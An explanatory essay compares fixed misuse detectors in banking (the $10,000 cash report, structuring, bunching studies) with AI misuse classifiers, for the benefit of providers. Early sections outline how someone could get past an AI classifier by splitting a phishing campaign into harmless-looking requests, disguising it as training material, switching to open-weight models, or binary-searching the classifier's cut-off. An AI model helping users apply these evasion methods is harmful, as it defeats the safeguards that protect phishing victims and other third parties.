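# How Evaders Adapt to Fixed Misuse Detectors: Lessons from Cash Reporting for AI

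## Fixed detectors and the choices they leave an evader

A fixed detector is a detection rule that gives the same verdict on the same input until someone changes it. Speed cameras and spam filters often work this way. Such rules are cheap to run at scale and treat everyone alike. But because the verdicts are consistent, a person who wants to get past the rule can find out what it misses, and a method that works once will keep working until the rule changes. Economists and criminologists have studied how people respond to this kind of enforcement since the 1960s and 1970s, in settings such as banking, customs and policing. Companies that sell access to AI models now face a similar problem.

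The best-known fixed detector is the US cash report. A bank or other financial institution must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. A fixed detector can therefore stay unchanged for half a century. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that his department is working on higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

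The AI counterpart is a misuse classifier, a model that scores a request or an answer for prohibited content. The operator picks a cut-off. If it is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system blocks a request that scores 0.81 and allows one that scores 0.79. People outside the company can't look up the cut-off in a statute, as a bank customer can with the $10,000 threshold, but the same text gets the same result until the operator retrains the model or moves the cut-off.

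Classifiers are one of several safeguards against misuse. A provider starts with a usage policy, its published rules on who may use its models and for what. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the Claude models, combines prohibitions for all users with extra requirements for high-risk uses and guidelines for settings such as products for minors. The model also refuses some requests because its developers trained it to. Classifiers run alongside the conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a set of classifiers that each detect one kind of violation, with human review as a further check. Providers can also penalise accounts, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* warns business customers that they may lose access over violations. Some providers also check who their users are. Anthropic's help-centre index, *Safeguards*, lists identity verification, age assurance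 and a verification programme for cybersecurity.

### What an evader can do

Suppose a man has $95,000 in drug money to bank, and a woman wants an AI model to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. Both know they must get past a detector.

Either of them can stop. If they go on, they can split the activity, for example into ten deposits of $9,500 or into requests for parts of the campaign that each look harmless. They can disguise it by passing the cash off as a restaurant's takings or the emails as material for staff security training. They can move elsewhere. The man might carry the cash abroad, and the woman might switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, which she can download and run without the developer's monitoring. They can change identity by recruiting other people to make the deposits or by opening new accounts. They can also probe the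 detector with small trials to learn what passes.

Probing works well against a fixed rule. Suppose a bank has a secret alert line somewhere between zero and $10,000, and a customer can see whether each deposit sets off an alert. A trial at $5,000 would rule out half the range, a second trial would rule out half of what remained, and after ten trials the customer would know the line to within about $10. This works only if the rule stays the same between trials and the customer can see the verdict. Banks hide the verdict by sending alerts to a bank officer rather than the customer, but a classifier that blocks a request usually reveals its verdict at once.

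Evaders combine these options and move between them. In the late 1980s, customs inspectors working for the Philippines skipped shipments declared at under $5,000. *Can Enforcement Backfire* (Yang 2008) describes importers who split their goods into batches below that threshold, and others who declared a false value. When the government cut the threshold to $2,500 and then to $500 during 1990, part of the trade moved to duty-exempt export zones.

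### When evasion pays

The usual starting point for explaining such choices is an essay that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. If *p* is the probability of conviction, *f* the punishment in money terms and *Y* the income from the offence, the expected utility is

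*p* · U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · U(*Y*).

For someone indifferent to risk, this equals *Y* − *pf*. If *G* is the gain over the best lawful alternative, offending is worthwhile as long as *G* > *pf*.

Becker's formula has no separate term for the effort of avoiding detection, which is the term that matters most here. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, supply it for money laundering. Their rational launderer wants to keep down the expected punishment and also the cost of splitting a large sum and managing the pieces. Adding an evasion cost *C* gives the condition that applies to any detector:

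*G* > *pf* + *C*.

The two terms on the right trade off, because an evader spends *C* to lower *p*. Knowing the exact line is therefore worth money. A launderer who knows that the line is $10,000 needs ten deposits to bank $95,000, but one who fears a secret line at $3,000 needs at least 32, with three times as many errands and chances to make a mistake.

An enforcer can raise any of the three quantities. Becker showed that a rise in *p* deters more than an equal percentage rise in *f* only if offenders like risk, and he thought the available figures on serious US crimes fit that case. For AI misuse, the penalty is often small. Prosecution aside, a blocked user stands to lose an account, and if a new one takes five minutes to open, *f* is close to zero and deterrence depends almost entirely on *C*. Identity checks raise *f* by making a replacement account harder to get.

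The condition also has to hold against the alternatives, since an evader compares methods with each other as well as with giving up. Yang models an importer with two ways of dodging duty. Each has a fixed cost *F*, such as setting up a front company, and a variable cost that grows with the square of the share of goods smuggled. Let *V* be the duty owed on all the firm's imports, *s* the share it smuggles and *a* the cost parameter of the method. The net gain is

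*Vs* − *as*² − *F*,

which is greatest at *s* = *V*/2*a*, where it equals *V*²/4*a* − *F*. A crackdown on method 1 raises *a*₁. If method 2 has the lower variable cost and the higher fixed cost, switching pays when

*V* > 2 √[ *a*₁*a*₂(*F*₂ − *F*₁) / (*a*₁ − *a*₂) ].

An example with invented numbers shows how a crackdown can reduce smuggling by small evaders but increase it among large ones. Method 1 has no fixed cost, and the crackdown raises *a*₁ from $150,000 to $400,000. Method 2 costs $27,000 to set up and has *a*₂ = $100,000. After the crackdown, switching to method 2 pays off for any firm that owes more than $120,000. A firm owing $100,000 stays with method 1 and cuts the share of goods it smuggles from 33% to 12.5%. A firm owing $160,000 switches to method 2 and raises its share from 53% to 80%. In the Philippine data, too, more trade switched methods where tariffs and import volumes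 were higher.

### Deterrence, displacement and diffusion

A fall in detected cases can therefore mean different things. Deterrence means that people offend less because they expect to be punished. Displacement means that unwanted activity moves to another method, place, time, target or service in response to enforcement. Diffusion of benefits is the reverse of displacement, in which unwanted activity also falls beyond the area or method that enforcement targeted.

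Thomas Reppetto published the standard list of five types of displacement in 1976. Andresen's *Displacement* (2010) defines each type, and Hesseling's *Displacement*, a review of 55 crime prevention studies, collects cases that fit them.

| Type | What the offender changes | A case from Hesseling |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial | The area | After four London Underground stations got cameras, some thefts and robberies moved to stations without them |
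| Temporal | The hour or day | Under a night curfew for juveniles in Detroit, the afternoon's share of reported crime rose from 13% to 22% |
| Tactical | The method | After London post offices put up security screens, robbers turned to threatening staff with firearms at the screen |
| Target | The victim or object, within the same area | Burglars on an English estate with new security devices turned to privately owned homes there |
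| Functional | The kind of crime | On the same estate, vehicle thefts went up |

Tactical and territorial displacement carry over most directly to AI. An evader who rewords a request changes method, and one who leaves for another provider changes place. Andresen also reports a sixth type, perpetrator displacement, which Robert Barr and Ken Pease added. In this type, one offender drops out and another takes their place. An AI provider may struggle to tell a new offender from a banned user who has returned under a new name.

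Displacement can cancel most of what enforcement gained. *Examine displacement to other targets, tactics and crime types*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes what happened when Britain required steering-column locks on new cars at the start of the 1970s. New cars' share of car thefts fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall theft rate hardly moved because thieves turned to older cars. That outcome is rare in the literature. Hesseling concluded that displacement is not inevitable and tends to be limited. A 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers, summarised by the Center, found displacement in 26% of the instances where evaluators had looked for it and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

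Those figures probably understate displacement, as Andresen illustrates with a grid of nine neighbourhoods. The police halve crime in the central one, from ten offences to five, and the other five offences move to five of the eight surrounding neighbourhoods, each of which goes from five offences to six. Total crime is unchanged, but each increase is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. An AI company that sees only its own traffic has even more trouble detecting displacement, because a user who leaves for a competitor looks the same as one who gave up.

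Diffusion happens largely because offenders misjudge the risk. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd cite a fleet of 80 buses in the north of England. The operator fitted live cameras to two buses and dummies to three, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet because the children responsible did not know which buses had cameras. They also describe discouragement, where the risk of arrest stays the same but the effort no longer seems worth the reward. A detector with a published threshold loses much of the deterrence that comes from misjudged risk, because a depositor who knows that reports start above $10,000 has no reason to worry that a $9,000 deposit will trigger that report.

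### Why most alarms are false

Because misuse is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. This is a problem with lowering the threshold to catch evaders who stay below it.

Suppose an AI provider handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are misuse. Its classifier catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate conversations. This produces 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so under 2% of alarms are correct. Catching all 100 cases of misuse would barely raise that share, which would stay under 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help much more, leaving about 1,000 false alarms and making about one alarm in twelve correct.

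*ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on setting cut-offs for language-model classifiers, makes the same point about reviewers' time. In its example, a false-positive rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts, and a rise to 1.5% sends 750. A provider with a limited number of reviewers is under constant pressure to keep its cut-off high, and an evader can avoid being flagged by staying below it.

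Stacking detectors reduces false alarms. If a second detector with the same error rates but independent errors checked the 5,095 alarms, about 90 true and 25 false ones would remain. In practice, two classifiers tend to misjudge the same conversations, so the gain is smaller. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage production system that uses a simple probe of the model's internal activity first and a combination of classifiers second.

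Useful cash reports are also diluted by the many others filed, though a CTR accuses nobody and so cannot be a false alarm in the same sense. Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through the main government portal.

### Threshold, behavioural and randomised detection

Threshold detection judges each item separately and flags or blocks any that exceeds a set amount or score. For example, the classifier with its cut-off at 0.8 lets through ten requests that each score 0.7.

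Behavioural detection means judging a pattern of actions over time, across transactions, sessions or accounts. For example, a bank officer might notice that one customer has deposited $9,500 on ten successive working days and file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Behavioural detection can be as fixed as a threshold. If the bank's software always flags five deposits above $9,000 in a month and flags nothing else, an evader who learns this will make only four such deposits a month.

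Randomised detection chooses by chance what gets close inspection, so nobody can predict it. Clarke and Weisburd recount a policing version proposed by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, in which short crackdowns rotate at random among times and places. The hope is that offenders who cannot tell where the risk is will overestimate it. Random inspection also makes repetition riskier for the evader. An act that passes a fixed rule once will pass it every time, but if each act has a 1% chance of inspection, someone who repeats it a hundred times has a 63% chance of being inspected at least once.

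## How the $10,000 cash report gave rise to structuring

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to make financial institutions help the government detect crime. The Act provided for cash reports but didn't specify an amount, and the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation. Each report identifies the person who handled the cash and the person they acted for, so investigators can search the reports for a suspect's name and find money they did not know about.

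For the next 15 years banks did not have to add transactions together, as GAO recounts. A courier could deposit $9,000 in the morning and $9,000 in the afternoon, and the bank had nothing to report. By the mid-1980s launderers were splitting drug money this way. Prosecutors struggled to stop them because the bank, not the customer, had the duty to report. In several federal appeals circuits, splitting deposits was not a crime, according to *Structuring*, a page in the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors.

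### How the government responded

Congress created the offence of structuring in October 1986, and the law took effect three months later. It bans anyone trying to evade the cash report from causing a bank not to file one, causing a bank to file a false or incomplete one, or splitting up transactions. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from the council of US bank regulators, explains that the offence covers cash "in any amount", on one or more days and at one or more institutions.

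Splitting a cash deposit is illegal if the purpose is to avoid a report. A shopkeeper who takes in $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday can legally deposit both sums. Someone who has $19,800 on Monday and splits it the same way to avoid a report commits an offence, even though the bank sees the same two deposits.

Since 1987, the Treasury has required banks to add up all the cash they know was paid in by or for one person in a day, and to file a CTR if the total exceeds $10,000. Banks must do the same for withdrawals. Each total covers all of a bank's branches and cash machines. The rule made it harder to avoid a report by splitting deposits. Before it, a man with $95,000 could pay it in at ten branches of one bank in an afternoon without triggering a report. Now he needs ten business days at that bank, ten different banks, or helpers whom the bank cannot connect to him.

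The total also depends on the bank knowing who is making each deposit, which matters when people pay into accounts that are not their own. Some banks told GAO that they record the depositor's details for deposits of $500 or more, while three large banks said they do not do so below $10,000. Banks that record details for smaller deposits are therefore better placed to notice a courier who pays $9,000 into each of several accounts.

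Splitting cash over several days still did not trigger a CTR. In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require reports of suspicious activity, and banks must now file a SAR when transactions of at least $5,000 give them reason to suspect structuring. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling by the Treasury bureau that collects both kinds of report, makes clear that banks need systems to look for structuring across days. Each bank has to fit its monitoring to its own products, customers and locations rather than apply a single test prescribed by FinCEN. An evader who learns what passes at one bank therefore can't be sure it will pass at the next.

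Evaders also adapted to a second threshold, the $3,000 in cash at which banks must keep records on customers who buy money orders or similar instruments. FFIEC describes customers who buy them in smaller amounts to avoid showing identification, then deposit them later. This leaves traces, because the money orders often have consecutive serial numbers and the same handwriting, and come in groups that total just under $3,000 or $10,000. The offence of structuring also covers this avoidance, as well as attempts to get round local orders that set lower reporting thresholds.

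### Ratzlaf v. United States

Because the offence depends on the defendant's purpose, courts had to decide what a defendant must have known. The criminal penalties applied to people who broke the law "willfully". Most appeals courts held that a defendant who knew about the cash report and split deposits to avoid it was guilty, whether or not they knew that splitting was a crime. One appeals court disagreed in 1993, and the Supreme Court took up the question.

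In January 1994 a sharply divided Supreme Court ruled for the defendant in *Ratzlaf v. United States*. It held that the government had to prove that the defendant knew the structuring was unlawful, and that knowing about the bank's duty to report was not enough. Investigators had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew this, and prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. According to the Department of Justice, the ruling also applied to past convictions, so people already found guilty began to petition the courts.

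Congress responded within the year by removing the word "willfully" from the structuring offence, in an amendment that took effect on 23 September 1994. Prosecutors now have to show that a person structured transactions, knew that banks report cash above $10,000, and meant to evade the report, but they no longer have to show that the person knew structuring was illegal.

The offence still depends on people knowing the threshold, because they can't intend to stay below a figure they don't know. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations told GAO that a higher threshold could hinder money-laundering cases by making a suspect's knowledge of it harder to prove. Publishing the threshold tells launderers how much they can deposit without triggering a report, but it also helps enforcers by making a run of $9,500 deposits look deliberate. An AI provider that keeps its cut-off secret can't draw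 the same inference from a request that scores just below it, so it would need other evidence of intent, such as a user repeatedly rewording a blocked request.

### The GAO audit

For its December 2024 audit, GAO analysed FinCEN's data on CTRs from fiscal years 2014 to 2023. It also surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports (197 replied) and interviewed officials, industry groups and 13 banks and credit unions.

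Agencies opened 5.4% of CTRs through FinCEN's portal over the ten years, or about 9 million reports. The share rises slowly as reports age. By the end of fiscal year 2023, agencies had opened 7.6% of the reports from fiscal year 2014.

That measure can be too low or too high. It leaves out investigators who read a report's main fields on the search page without opening it, and agencies that download the data into their own systems. But it also counts reports that nobody read, since a user can download up to 5,000 at a time. When GAO included the agencies' own systems, it found that agencies had accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023.

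The reports still have value despite their low use, because agencies treat them as an archive and nobody can tell in advance which report will match a future suspect. GAO estimated from its survey that 96% of agencies had used CTRs over the previous three years and that 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. The same survey suggests that other records could often replace CTRs. An estimated 90% of agencies could have used SARs instead, and 64% could have done so with similar efficiency.

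GAO also calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023, so inflation has tightened the rule even though the threshold hasn't changed. A launderer with $95,000 must now split it into ten deposits to stay under the threshold. The equivalent sum in 1972, about $13,000, would have taken only two. More lawful customers also exceed the threshold now. Filings rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in fiscal year 2023. A threshold that kept pace with inflation would have cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

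### Proposals to raise the threshold

Two bills in Congress would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000. Senators John Kennedy and Tim Scott introduced the STREAMLINE Act in October 2025, and Representative Barry Loudermilk sponsors a House bill, the Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act. Both would also raise certain SAR thresholds, including one from $5,000 to $10,000, and adjust the figures for inflation every five years, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Its publisher, the American Bankers Association, supports both bills. The House Financial Services Committee approved Loudermilk's bill in January 2026 and sent it to the full House in March (*H.R. 1799*, 2026).

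The Treasury could also raise the threshold without Congress, since it set the figure. FinCEN proposed a broad reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes in April 2026 but left the threshold out. In a letter that June, leaders of the House Financial Services Committee urged FinCEN to make the increase a priority. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July that the Treasury's top leadership was discussing the thresholds (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September, PYMNTS reported Bessent as saying that the Treasury might also consider how long a bank has known a customer. The $10,000 threshold was still in force then.

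In October 2025 FinCEN eased some of the duties around the threshold by issuing guidance on reporting transactions close to it. The guidance is part of an effort, mentioned in American Banker's *Senate Republicans propose raising SAR threshold to $30K*, to reduce the burden of suspicious activity reports (SARs). Regulators had long warned banks against treating every transaction just under the threshold as an offence. Under FFIEC guidance, banks should look into the customer's history before drawing a conclusion.

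The case for a higher threshold rests mainly on cost. FinCEN's figures imply that a CTR costs about $3.40 to file, but some banks and credit unions told GAO that the true cost was $10 to $81. Rep. Loudermilk's office predicts in *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) that the changes would cut the compliance burden by 60% to 80%. That is plausible for CTRs, because many involve sums close to the threshold. GAO found that a $20,000 threshold would have removed 65% of filings in fiscal year 2023. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that nobody has published data showing that $10,000 is the right figure for catching criminals.

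Most law enforcement agencies disagree, and an estimated 76% told GAO that raising the threshold would harm their ability to fight crime. A higher threshold would let launderers avoid reports with fewer deposits. A launderer with $1 million needs 106 deposits of $9,500 to stay below $10,000, which takes about five months at one deposit per business day. With a $30,000 threshold, the launderer would need 34 deposits of $29,500, which would take seven weeks.

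The alternatives also have weaknesses. GAO suggested that FinCEN could exempt more low-risk customers, and some investigators favoured exempting well-established restaurants and petrol stations. This would remove many useless reports, but launderers could easily hide drug money among an exempt restaurant's takings. If the threshold rose the longer someone had been a customer, launderers would have a reason to recruit people with old accounts.

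### Whom the offence catches

Structuring is a crime even when the money was legally obtained. Some lawful customers split deposits because they dislike giving personal details. Bank staff told GAO that people who learn about the cash report sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it up. The bank must then file a suspicious activity report (SAR), which still includes their personal details, along with the reasons their behaviour looked suspicious.

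The best evidence on who gets caught comes from TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The reviewers randomly selected 306 of the 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized assets, mainly for structuring, through civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting the owner. They dropped five cases that did not fit and set aside 23 because they could not tell where the money came from.

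In 252 of the remaining 278 cases, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money was connected to any crime other than structuring. The IRS had established tax violations in only 21 of those 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of bank transactions to obtain seizure warrants, and in most cases they interviewed the owner only afterwards. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 cases, and in 43 of these TIGTA found no sign that investigators had considered the explanations. Some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures, in which the government took the money early and then negotiated a settlement. Only one of the 252 owners pursued her case until a judge decided it, and she won because the government had missed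 a filing deadline.

The 91% figure does not mean that nine in ten people who structure are otherwise honest. The sample covered only civil seizures, and prosecutors may have handled more of the serious criminals through criminal forfeiture. Investigators could also take the money without evidence of another crime, so the lack of such evidence may reflect how little they looked for it. The review covers only people whom this kind of enforcement reached, and it probably under-represents those who are best at evasion, since a shopkeeper who makes repeated $9,500 deposits into one account is much easier to spot than a gang that spreads its cash across many people and banks.

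The Justice Department's review gives a less favourable picture of the owners. In *Testimony of John P. Cronan*, Cronan (2018) told Congress that the department had considered 256 petitions for the return of money forfeited in IRS structuring cases. It granted 41, returning $1.9 million, and denied 215, keeping $22.2 million. The reasons for denial included convictions, evidence of fraud or drug crime, and further structuring after the seizure. But the rules required the department to presume each forfeiture was valid, and people who had structured transactions did not count as innocent owners. They could only ask for leniency, so a denial did not necessarily mean the department had found another crime.

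By then the government had narrowed its approach. In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in unusual circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they dropped to 22 in 2015. In March 2015 the Justice Department limited its prosecutors too. Those who had not filed criminal charges could generally seize money only if they had probable cause linking it to some other unlawful activity.

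AI providers could make the same mistake. A system that screens for signs of evasion, such as repeated rewording or requests just short of a prohibited topic, will also flag researchers and curious users who have no reason to hide what they are doing. If the provider suspends accounts for these patterns before investigating, most of the people it penalizes may be honest users.

### Did the rule fail to deter launderers?

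Financial institutions noted structuring on SARs more than 900,000 times in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. That number counts suspected attempts to avoid the cash report, including attempts by people with legal money. It does not measure how much laundering would have taken place without the rule, so frequent structuring does not necessarily mean the rule failed. Nobody has measured how much criminal cash entered the banks before and after 1972, or with and without the $10,000 threshold, and people who gave up on laundering, or never tried it, do not appear in the records.

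The government has not collected the evidence needed to show that CTRs work, either. GAO found that FinCEN had no performance goals specific to CTRs. Only an estimated 13% of law enforcement agencies tracked their use of the reports. Of the 23 agencies that described their tracking, only two recorded any information about outcomes.

The weaker claim that the rule makes laundering harder has better support. According to FFIEC, anyone who needs to turn criminal cash into bank deposits or similar assets will probably have to structure it, unless they smuggle it abroad or mix it with the income of a real business. Each option takes money or time, and most require accomplices who may talk. Researchers can also look for structuring statistically, because it should cause transactions to cluster just below the threshold.

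Most of the law enforcement officials whom GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the report and change their behaviour to avoid it. Many argued that this makes them easier to catch by other means, especially through SARs. These officials have an interest in keeping the rule, but their argument has some merit. A launderer who deposits $95,000 at once produces one CTR among some 20 million that year, and nothing in it marks him as a suspect. If he splits the money into ten deposits and the bank notices, it files a SAR that describes his conduct as suspicious. From 2019 to 2022, investigators accessed structuring SARs through FinCEN's portal more than 450,000 times a year.

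If the bank does not notice the structuring, however, it files no report, and the government learns less than it would have from a single large deposit. Whether the threshold helps or hurts therefore depends on how often banks recognise structuring. We cannot measure this from SAR counts, because they leave out the structuring that banks missed.

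## Measuring avoidance below public and secret thresholds

Structuring that a bank fails to notice produces no SAR, but it leaves a trace in the bank's transaction data. If many customers trim a $10,500 deposit to $9,900, the data will show unusually many deposits just under $10,000 and unusually few just over it. Economists call the excess below the threshold bunching and can estimate its size without knowing which customers acted on purpose. In *Bunching*, Kleven (2016) traces the method to research on taxation and notes that other fields have begun to use it.

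### How bunching estimation works

To measure an excess, researchers need to know how many transactions would have fallen just below the threshold if the rule had not existed. Nobody can observe that, so they infer it from transactions further away:

1. They sort the transactions into bins of equal width, such as $10, and count the transactions in each bin.
2. They set aside the bins near the threshold, where avoidance would show up, and fit a smooth curve to the counts in the other bins.
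3. They extend the curve across the gap, which gives a predicted count for each bin they set aside.
4. They subtract the predicted counts from the observed ones.

The curve is usually a polynomial. With a third-degree polynomial, the predicted count in bin *j* is

*ĉⱼ* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*zⱼ* + *β*₂*zⱼ*² + *β*₃*zⱼ*³,

where *zⱼ* is the bin's distance from the threshold and the *β*s are the values that best fit the other bins. If *cⱼ* is the observed count, the excess is

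*B* = Σ (*cⱼ* − *ĉⱼ*),

added up over the bins set aside below the threshold. A busy threshold will have a larger *B* than a quiet one even if people avoid both equally, so researchers divide by *h*, the average predicted count per bin:

*b* = *B* / *h*.

Here is an example with invented numbers, a threshold of $1,000 and bins $20 wide.

| Transaction size | Predicted | Observed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
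| $900–919 | 110 | 112 | 2 |
| $920–939 | 105 | 115 | 10 |
| $940–959 | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| $960–979 | 95 | 160 | 65 |
| $980–999 | 90 | 233 | 143 |
| Total | 500 | 750 | 250 |

The average predicted count is 100 per bin, so *b* = 250/100 = 2.5. The excess therefore equals the number of transactions the curve predicts for two and a half average bins. The curve predicts 500 transactions across all five bins, so the excess is 50% of the expected total, not 2.5 times it. Dividing *b* by the number of bins gives this proportion. Mavrokonstantis (2022), in *Introduction to the bunching Package*, a guide to software for the method, uses nearly the same measure but divides by the predicted count at the threshold itself.

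*Ready, Set, Bunch!*, an introduction on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, sets out the two assumptions behind the estimate. First, people move in only one direction and not very far, so the bins outside the gap are unaffected. Second, the counts would have followed a smooth curve without the rule. The second assumption is harder to defend, because different curves give different predictions for the gap and no data exist to choose between them. Researchers usually try several curves and gap widths to check that the result holds.

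Round numbers are another source of error. People like to pay or trade exactly $1,000 whether or not a rule applies there, and Mavrokonstantis warns that ignoring this can badly overestimate bunching at a round threshold. One remedy is to repeat the calculation at a placebo threshold, a nearby round number with no rule attached. If transactions bunch there too, the rule may not be the cause of the bunching at the real threshold.

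### Cryptocurrency customers and the 1,000-dollar line

Banks rarely share transaction data with researchers, but cryptocurrency exchanges publish theirs. Nershi (2025) used this data in *How strong are international standards in practice?* to study a rule much like the cash reporting rule. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, called on countries to make exchanges screen customers who make transactions of at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Screening means verifying a customer's identity and collecting information about their income.

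Some countries, including Japan and Estonia, responded by requiring screening above the threshold. The United States and Australia required it for every customer, whatever the amount, and Turkey had no rules in place by the July 2020 deadline. Keeping a trade to $990 therefore helped customers avoid screening only in the first group of countries, so only that group should show bunching.

Nershi's servers collected trades of Bitcoin and Ethereum for ordinary currencies from 1 July to 3 September 2020, querying each exchange every 15 to 150 seconds. They recorded about 150 million transactions on 66 exchanges. The final sample covers 45 trading pairs, such as Bitcoin for dollars, on 22 exchanges. Nershi sorted trades into bins 10 dollars or euros wide and set aside the bins covering the 100 dollars or euros below the threshold.

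On Binance US, which had to screen everyone, the estimate of *b* was 0.04 (standard error 1.96), so there was no sign of bunching. On Coinmetro, in Estonia, the estimate was 58.80 (standard error 8.36).

Nershi interprets the Coinmetro figure of 58.8 as nearly 59 times more trades below the threshold than predicted. That is about ten times too high, because the paper's formula divides the excess by the average predicted count of a single bin, and the gap contains ten bins. The excess was therefore about six times the total predicted for the gap.

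The same correction makes the wider results much smaller. Across the exchanges that screened above a threshold, most estimates were between two and three, and the estimate for Bitcoin trades in yen was about eight. Nershi again describes these as multiples of the expected number of trades. If all the gaps contained ten bins, the excess was about 20% to 30% in most cases and 80% for Bitcoin in yen. The change of units does not affect statistical significance, and all the results are significant except the one for Ethereum in yen, which showed no bunching below the real threshold.

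On exchanges that screened everyone or no one, Nershi found no significant excess of trades just below $1,000. Ethereum trades on the exchanges that screened everyone even showed a shortfall there, because customers liked round numbers and, with no reason to stay below $1,000, rounded up to it.

The placebo thresholds, at 500 and 1,500 dollars or euros, mostly support the same conclusion. Exchanges with threshold screening generally showed no significant bunching below either. But Ethereum trades in yen bunched below both, and some trades on the other exchanges bunched below $500. Nershi attributes the bunching below $500 to the larger number of small trades on those exchanges. That may be right, but the method can still show a significant excess where no rule exists. The comparison between exchanges is therefore stronger evidence than any single estimate.

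Trades could also bunch below $1,000 because customers often buy and sell round quantities of cryptocurrency. If Bitcoin costs $9,500, an order for 0.1 bitcoin comes to $950, just below the threshold, even if the customer has never heard of screening. Nershi argues that prices varied by the minute and between exchanges, which would spread such orders out. The comparison with unregulated exchanges also counts against this explanation, because their customers presumably like round quantities too, and their trades did not bunch below $1,000.

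### Before and after a rule in the British Virgin Islands

Customers in different countries may differ in ways unrelated to screening. Studying a rule change in one place helps separate the effect of screening from those differences. On 10 July 2020, the regulator in the British Virgin Islands told cryptocurrency businesses to screen customers for transactions of $1,000 or more. Nershi compared trading on two exchanges there with trading on unregulated exchanges, before and after that date. Subtracting the change on the unregulated exchanges removes the effects of market-wide events, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin.

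The outcome was each $10 bin's daily share of the trades within a $500 range around the threshold. The range has 50 bins, so an even spread would put 2% of trades in each.

| | Rise in the bin just below $1,000 | Average rise per bin in the five bins below $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 7.6 percentage points | 1.8 percentage points |
| Ethereum | 3.4 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |

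Most of the extra trades were within $10 of the threshold, as one would expect from customers who knew exactly where it was. Nershi found no significant change below $500 or $1,500.

Nershi rightly does not treat this result as definitive. The data begin only nine days before the new guidance, too short a period to establish that the two groups of exchanges had been following the same trend. The guidance set no date for screening to start, so nobody outside the exchanges knows when it did. Bitcoin trades on the two exchanges also bunched significantly below $1,000 before the guidance. Nershi suggests that customers may have anticipated the guidance, but the estimate of *b* for Bitcoin was slightly lower afterwards than before, which is hard to reconcile with a large response to the rule. The Ethereum result does not have this problem, because Ethereum trades did not bunch significantly before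 the guidance.

The data also do not show why customers avoided screening. Screening was free, and a customer who passed it once could then trade any amount. Nershi points to criminals' wish to stay hidden, but people who dislike handing over identity documents would produce the same pattern. The estimates include avoidance by both groups, much as counts of suspected structuring include shopkeepers with legally earned cash.

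The exchanges could have noticed the bunching themselves. FATF members required them to look for laundering risks in their own business as well as apply the threshold, and FATF guidance lists transactions structured to avoid reporting as a warning sign. Nershi concludes that the exchanges had not dealt with the bunching, because it persisted, and proposes random screening. Two months is a short time to judge a new system, but an excess just below the legal threshold that lasted that long should not have been hard to spot.

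### Spanish firms that stayed small on paper

The cryptocurrency data record trades but do not identify customers, so they cannot show how many customers ignored the threshold or what the others did to stay below it. Spanish company accounts provide some of this information. Since 1995, Spain's tax authority has had a special unit for firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms above and below this threshold pay the same tax rates and file the same information, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are more experienced.

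In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) examined 285,570 firms with revenues between €3 million and €9 million. They found significant bunching below the threshold in every year from 1995 to 2007. Firms that would otherwise have been just above the threshold lowered their reported revenue by an average of €94,000, or about 1.6%.

That average includes firms that did not react. Those that did cut their reported revenue by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%. If the lower estimate is right, about two-thirds of the firms just above the line stayed there, even though a small cut would have taken them out of the unit's reach. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez attribute this to the costs of evasion, such as keeping a second set of books or turning away customers who want to pay by card. Even when a threshold is public, many people who could use that information do not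 find it worth the trouble.

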